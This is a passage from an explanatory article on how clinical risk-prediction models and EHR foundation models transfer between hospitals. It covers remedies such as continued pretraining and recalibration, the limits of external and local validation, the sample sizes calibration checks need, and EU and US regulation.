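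The renaming test shows that descriptions help with unfamiliar names. With the same patients and outcomes, replacing random embeddings with meaningful ones raised the AUC from 0.780 to 0.848. Guo and colleagues point out that this is 97.1% of the AUC of a model pretrained on the hospital's own names. But random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and PORTER's improvement over that was only about 93% of the other model's.

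The Boston result is harder to interpret. The model with a fixed list of codes had to drop 69% of the events, yet its AUC was only 0.013 lower than PORTER's. PORTER did about as well as the fixed-list model with random embeddings, which have no medical meaning, and slightly worse than it without numerical results. PORTER's advantage in Boston therefore depended on both the descriptions and its handling of numbers.

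PORTER also did better in Toronto than a method that turned the whole record into text, with an average AUC of 0.884 compared with 0.863. PORTER needed far less computing because it could reuse the same patient embedding for every task.

All four methods depend on the quality of the descriptions, and none can detect when two hospitals use the same description for different kinds of patients.

### Training on several health systems

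Training on records from several places exposes a model to more kinds of patients, codes and care. Sun and colleagues combined records from more than 3 million patients in Taiwan with those of 2 million in the United States. They matched codes between the countries using official conversion tables where these existed, and used a language model to match many of the remaining local codes. When data were limited, adding matched records from the other country improved the model more than repeating records from one country.

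This shows that new records are more useful than repeated ones, but not that records from another country are better than the same number of new records from the original country. The combined model also did better than CLMBR at predicting new diagnoses at Stanford from few examples. But it came in versions with up to 2.4 billion parameters, compared with 141 million for CLMBR, so its size may explain some of the advantage.

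Other evidence for training on several sites is mixed. The American mortality models transferred better when they were trained on whole regions, but this also gave them more training patients. The kidney transplant model trained on data from all the countries still ranked patients poorly.

Combining data from several sites can also make a model transfer worse if the outcome is more common at some of them. In the chest X-ray experiment, pneumonia rates differed greatly between the two training hospitals, so the network learned to recognise the hospital, which made it less accurate elsewhere. Models that use coded records could similarly learn to recognise a patient's country, since the codes can reveal it, as they did in the European injury data.

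Developers can reduce the risk that a model relies on recognising the training sites by selecting training patients so that the outcome is equally common at every site. They should also keep at least one health system out of the training data and use it to compare versions of the model. A version that relies on recognising the training sites should do worse on that system's patients.

### Recalibration and fine-tuning

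Recalibration uses local outcomes to correct a model's predicted risks by adjusting the calibration intercept, or both the intercept and the slope. Neither adjustment normally changes how patients rank by risk, so recalibration can't reverse a drop in AUC.

Recalibration works best when the error is similar for everyone. In the invented example of two coding rules, system A's model predicts a 6% risk of death for patients with the code and 2% for everyone else, while the true risks in system B are 14% and 2.04%. Recalibrating with an intercept of 3.1 and a slope of 1.8 would correct both predictions, but only because the model has no other input.

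Suppose the model also uses age, and being ten years older doubles the odds of death in both systems. A slope of 1.8 would turn that doubling into a 3.5-fold increase. The best single slope would be too small for the code and too large for age, so the hospital would need to change the code's weight and leave age's weight as it is.

Fine-tuning can make such changes because it retrains the model's weights on local outcomes. A version that takes less computation trains only a new last layer and keeps the rest of the model fixed. With enough local patients, either method could train the model to treat asthma as dangerous in a hospital that keeps patients with asthma on an ordinary ward. Fine-tuning separately for each hospital also helped in the New York study of hospital notes.

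Fine-tuning on local outcomes can correct for differences in coding, care or patients without showing which of them caused the error. If the local outcomes are badly recorded, the model will also learn the recording errors.

### The Stanford model in Toronto and Boston

Continued pretraining adapts a model to the target hospital by training it further to predict the next event in that hospital's patient records, without using outcomes. *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* (Guo, Fries and colleagues, 2024) tested this with CLMBR at the children's hospital in Toronto and the Boston hospital. The study predicted eight outcomes, including death in hospital, long stays and abnormal blood tests.

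The team compared CLMBR with gradient boosting and with a foundation model of the same design, both trained entirely on local data. They gave CLMBR a new last layer trained on local outcomes. The table shows the average AUCs. Those in the last row were calculated from the results for each outcome.

| Model | Toronto | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Local gradient boosting | 0.855 | 0.807 |
| CLMBR | 0.880 | 0.828 |
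| CLMBR with continued pretraining | 0.901 | 0.848 |
| Local foundation model | 0.899 | 0.848 |

Without continued pretraining, CLMBR's AUC was not significantly different from that of local gradient boosting. With continued pretraining, CLMBR performed significantly better than gradient boosting and matched the foundation models trained locally from scratch. Both versions were also better calibrated than gradient boosting.

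Continued pretraining improved CLMBR without adding codes to its vocabulary, so the improvement can't have come from filling in missing codes. CLMBR caught up with the local foundation model despite processing 51% fewer events in Toronto and 31% fewer in Boston. It probably benefited from learning how the codes it already knew were used locally, though the additional training may also have made it a stronger model in general. The much larger number of patients it was trained on may have helped make up for the missing codes.

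Continued pretraining needed 10% of the local training records in Toronto and 40% in Boston to produce results that were not significantly different from those of a foundation model trained on all the local records. Toronto had many more patients, so both shares are very roughly 100,000 patients. Continued pretraining was also 58 to 70% faster than training from scratch. It could therefore save a large hospital a lot of work, but a small one might not have enough records.

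After continued pretraining, CLMBR needed only 128 labelled examples, half of them with the outcome, to match gradient boosting trained on all the data. Collecting those examples could still take a long time if the outcome is rare. Dangerously low sodium occurred in 92 of the 37,960 Toronto patients, so finding 64 cases would require about 26,000 patients. The team also used larger sets of labelled patients to choose the model's settings, so a hospital with only 128 examples might not get the same results.

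The choice of starting model also mattered. In Toronto, a foundation model pretrained in Boston had an average AUC of 0.851, compared with 0.880 for CLMBR. In Boston, the model pretrained in Toronto averaged 0.782, compared with 0.828 for CLMBR. Guo and colleagues attribute CLMBR's advantage to its larger and more varied set of patients. The test patients were all children in Toronto and all adults in Boston, and Stanford's records include both, so CLMBR may have done better mainly because its training data included patients of the right age.

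### Choosing a remedy

| Cause | Remedy | Data needed | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome is more or less common, but nothing else has changed | Prevalence correction or a new calibration intercept | The local prevalence or a sample of local outcomes | Errors remain if care or coding also differs |
| The same condition has different codes | Mapping to a common data model | A reliable match for each local code | Some codes have no match, and others lose detail |
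| The model has never seen some of the codes | Embeddings based on descriptions | A clear description of each code | The same description may apply to different patients |
| The training data include too few kinds of patients | Training on several health systems | Matched records from each system | The model may learn to recognise the site |
| Codes follow each other in different patterns | Continued pretraining | Very roughly 100,000 local patients in the Toronto and Boston tests, without outcomes | The model still can't read codes missing from its list |
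| The same code is used for different patients | Fine-tuning or refitting | Local outcomes for patients with and without the code | The coding rules may change again |
| Patients receive different care | Fine-tuning or refitting | Local outcomes for the affected patients | The model can't predict the effect of care that nobody there receives |

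## Is one external validation enough?

Hospitals considering a model rarely have their own results for it, so they rely on tests done elsewhere. Researchers have traditionally treated success on an independent dataset as the main sign that a model is ready for use in other places. *From bedside to bench*, a 2026 article on clinical AI research, calls external validation essential for any tool meant for use outside the setting where it was developed.

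External validation can be easy to pass. Van Calster and colleagues describe studies that declare a model validated because its AUC exceeds 0.7 or 0.8, or because the original AUC lies within the confidence interval of the new one. Neither test measures calibration, and a model passes the second more easily in a small study because fewer patients give a wider interval.

### What one test shows about the next hospital

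Researchers tested a model that predicts death in hospital from COVID-19 on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Van Calster and colleagues report the average results, along with 95% prediction intervals, which estimate the range of results to expect at a new site:

| Measure | Average | Expected range at a new site |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.77 | 0.63 to 0.87 |
| Actual deaths ÷ predicted deaths | 0.65 | 0.23 to 1.89 |
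| Calibration slope | 0.50 | 0.34 to 0.66 |

A single test could have found that the model predicted four times too many deaths or only about half the true number, depending on the site. The slope was more consistent and stayed well below 1 across the whole range, so the model's predictions are probably too extreme almost everywhere. With 24 tests, researchers could separate a general fault in the model from errors that depend on the site, which one test can't do.

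The type of hospital also matters. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at other centres. Every model in the study had a higher AUC at the cancer centres, so results from a cancer centre would have overestimated the models' performance at a regional hospital.

Validation results also go out of date. In 2001, EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of death after heart surgery, predicted an average mortality of 5.6% for British and Irish patients, and 4.1% died. By 2011 the average prediction had risen to 7.6%, while actual mortality had fallen to 2.8%. The model went from overestimating deaths by about a third to predicting 2.7 times as many as occurred. Its AUC did not systematically decline, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the change.

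Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no prediction model is ever truly validated. They still want many more external tests, at a wide range of sites, to measure how much performance varies. They also recommend a local test before a hospital starts using a model. They question why some journals require an external validation in every paper that presents a new model, since this may encourage developers to report only a favourable one.

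### Testing at every hospital

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, not because they represent the places where the model will be used. Success at a second hospital therefore can't establish that a model will be reliable at a third.

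They consider this especially true of models whose inputs depend on how a hospital delivers care. They write that if a readmission model worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, people should ask why, given how much patients, care and data collection differ. They add that a model's usefulness depends on what staff do with its predictions, which an AUC from another hospital doesn't measure.

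In their alternative, a hospital first tests the model on its own past records. It then runs the model in silent mode, recording the predictions without using them in care, and compares them with patients' outcomes. It fine-tunes the model on the data from this period and repeats the tests regularly after the model goes into use. They cite Epic's decision to tune its sepsis model to each hospital as an example of a company moving in this direction.

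*All models are local* (2023), a longer version of the article, argues that nobody has a validated measure of similarity between populations. This is a problem for a hospital without suitable data, which might prefer a model that worked in a similar population. The paper also notes that two hospitals can have similar patients but work very differently. The invented hospitals A and B, which had identical admission records but treated asthma differently, are an extreme example.

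The longer version also suggests that external validation may not be necessary, which is harder to accept. The arguments show that an external test is not enough, but one can still expose a poor model before every hospital spends time and money testing it themselves. When the Michigan team found that Epic's sepsis model missed most cases there, hundreds of other hospitals had a reason to check their own alerts. A hospital choosing among ten models could also use external results to decide which two are worth testing locally.

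*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications*, a 2026 review, takes a middle position, proposing that the tests should depend on where a model will be used and how much harm an error could do. For a model that a hospital builds for its own use, tests on later local patients and a silent period may be enough before a clinical trial. Tests at other institutions become important when the model is meant to work elsewhere.

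### Local testing has its own problems

Repeated local tests are hard to interpret once staff act on a model's predictions. Suppose 100 patients have a predicted readmission risk of 20%, and the hospital sends a nurse to each. If the visits prevent half the readmissions, only ten patients return, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk twofold. Recalibrating it would lower the prediction for similar patients to 10%. If the hospital sends nurses only to patients with a predicted risk above 15%, the next group would get no visits, and their actual risk would be 20% again.

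A silent period avoids this problem because nobody acts on the predictions, but it delays any benefit from the model. It is also impractical for models that predict outcomes years ahead. A hospital can test such a model on old records instead, though care and coding may have changed since then.

Local testing also costs money and needs staff who can do it. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a study of 2,425 American hospitals that use predictive models. Only 61% evaluated the models' accuracy locally, and 44% checked them for bias. Well-resourced health systems ran these checks more often than rural hospitals and those serving deprived areas. If local testing replaced external validation, hospitals with the fewest resources could be left with no useful evidence.

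### How many outcomes does a small hospital need?

Even with staff to do the work, a small hospital may have too few outcomes. The simplest calibration check divides the actual number of outcomes by the number the model predicted. A ratio of 1 means the total is right. If the predictions are correct on average, the uncertainty in this ratio is approximately

standard error of the logarithm of the ratio = √((1 − p) ÷ number of outcomes)

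where p is the share of patients with the outcome. To get a 95% confidence interval, the analyst multiplies the standard error by 1.96, adds the result to the logarithm of the ratio and subtracts it, then converts both figures back to ratios.

Take an invented hospital with 1,000 relevant patients a year, of whom 5% die. Suppose the model predicts exactly the right number of deaths:

| Years of data | Deaths | 95% interval for actual ÷ predicted deaths |
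|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.76 to 1.31 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.83 to 1.21 |
| 4 | 200 | 0.87 to 1.14 |
| 8 | 400 | 0.91 to 1.10 |

After one year, the hospital couldn't rule out that the model underestimates deaths by nearly a quarter. It would need about 110 deaths, or a little over two years of data, to know the ratio of observed to predicted deaths to within roughly 20%. Knowing it to within 10% would take about 400 deaths, and by then the model or the hospital would probably have changed.

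Large errors show up much sooner. If the model predicted an average risk of 17% and the true risk was 5%, it would predict 34 deaths among the first 200 patients, and about ten would occur. The interval for the ratio of observed to predicted deaths would run from roughly 0.16 to 0.54, so the hospital could be fairly sure within a few months that the predictions were much too high.

Errors that affect only some patients take longer to find. Suppose the hospital treats 20 pneumonia patients with asthma a year, and the model gives each a 5% risk of death when the true risk is 15%. The model would predict one death a year, but about three patients would die. Even if the model were right, three or more deaths would occur in about 8% of years. After three years, there would be about nine deaths instead of the predicted three, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation. But the hospital would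 need to have chosen to look at asthma in advance, because if it checked many small groups of patients, a few would have surprising results by chance.

A check of the calibration slope or curve also needs more data than a check of the total. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommended at least 100 patients with the outcome and ideally 200 or more. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, advise calculating the number for each model instead. Their example is a model that predicts whether adults in hospital with COVID-19 will deteriorate, which happens to 43% of them:

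| What the test measures | Target width of the 95% interval | Patients needed | Outcomes among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.1 | 347 | 149 |
| Actual ÷ predicted outcomes | 0.22 | 423 | 182 |
| Calibration slope | 0.3 | 949 | 408 |

Riley and colleagues simulated tests of a perfectly calibrated model, each with only 100 patients. For patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the calibration curves gave estimates of the actual risk anywhere from 0 to about 30%. A hospital could easily reject a good model or accept a bad one on such evidence. A test also needs more patients to estimate the calibration slope when their predicted risks vary less.

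Small hospitals can combine their records to increase the sample, as Riley and colleagues suggest, but the combined result may hide differences between hospitals. If a model predicts too many deaths in one hospital and too few in another, the total may look right. If the model's calibration has hardly varied in external tests at 20 similar hospitals, a small hospital can reasonably rely on a modest local check for large errors. If it has varied as much as that of the COVID-19 mortality model, results from elsewhere are little help.

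### How often researchers test transfer

Many models have not passed even one external test. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a 2026 review, found external or multicentre validation in 15 of the records it analysed in detail (5.5%) and a randomised evaluation in 16 (5.8%). The review covers many kinds of medical AI, so these figures may not apply to models that predict risk from health records.

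A 2026 review of foundation models for electronic health records found that 26% of studies tested whether the model transferred and that none described deployment in patient care. Most of these models therefore still need a first test in another health system. Repeated local validation becomes relevant only when a hospital wants to use one of them.

### What the law requires in Europe

The European Union's AI Act regulates the data that developers use to train, validate and test "high-risk" systems. Under Article 10(4), the data must take account of the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system is meant to be used, as far as its purpose requires. Under Article 42, a system trained and tested on data that reflect this setting is presumed to comply with this requirement.

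Under the rule, the developer of an American model intended for German hospitals would probably have to consider differences such as the missing heart failure codes in the Berlin test, although the rule does not say that the model must be trained on German records. The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to monitor them and, where they control the input data, to make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It does not explicitly require each hospital to measure a model's accuracy on its own patients.

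These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules and took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, including the triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

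Developers also lack detailed instructions on how to comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards meant to support the high-risk rules. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

The rules for medical devices may change again before 2028. During negotiations over the amending law, the industry association MedTech Europe (2026) argued for applying the AI requirements only through the EU's existing device laws. That proposal was rejected. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that AI-enabled devices remain within the AI Act's high-risk rules.

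A separate proposal from the European Commission would reverse this. According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, the high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to medical devices, and the Commission would have to write AI requirements into device law instead. The reform is not yet law, but the European Parliament's health committee voted on it on 3 December 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee kept most of the Commission's proposal, with some changes. The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

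### American and British rules

The United States has relied more on disclosure. A 2024 federal rule, HTI-1, covers predictive tools that developers supply as part of certified EHR software. From January 2025, it required developers to show users how they had selected the training data, how relevant those data were to the intended setting, and how the tool had performed in any external test. A developer with no external test could state that the information was unavailable. The rule helped hospitals learn about a model's origins but did not require anyone to test it locally. In December 2025 the government proposed removing these disclosure requirements, so hospitals will need to check whether they still apply.

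In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration and its British and Canadian counterparts published ten shared principles for machine learning in medical devices. These call for training and test data that represent the intended patients, and for monitoring once a device is in use. In a draft from January 2025, the American agency also asked developers to explain where their data came from and how well the data represent the intended patients. Both documents are non-binding guidance, and neither calls for every hospital that buys a device to test it on its own patients first.
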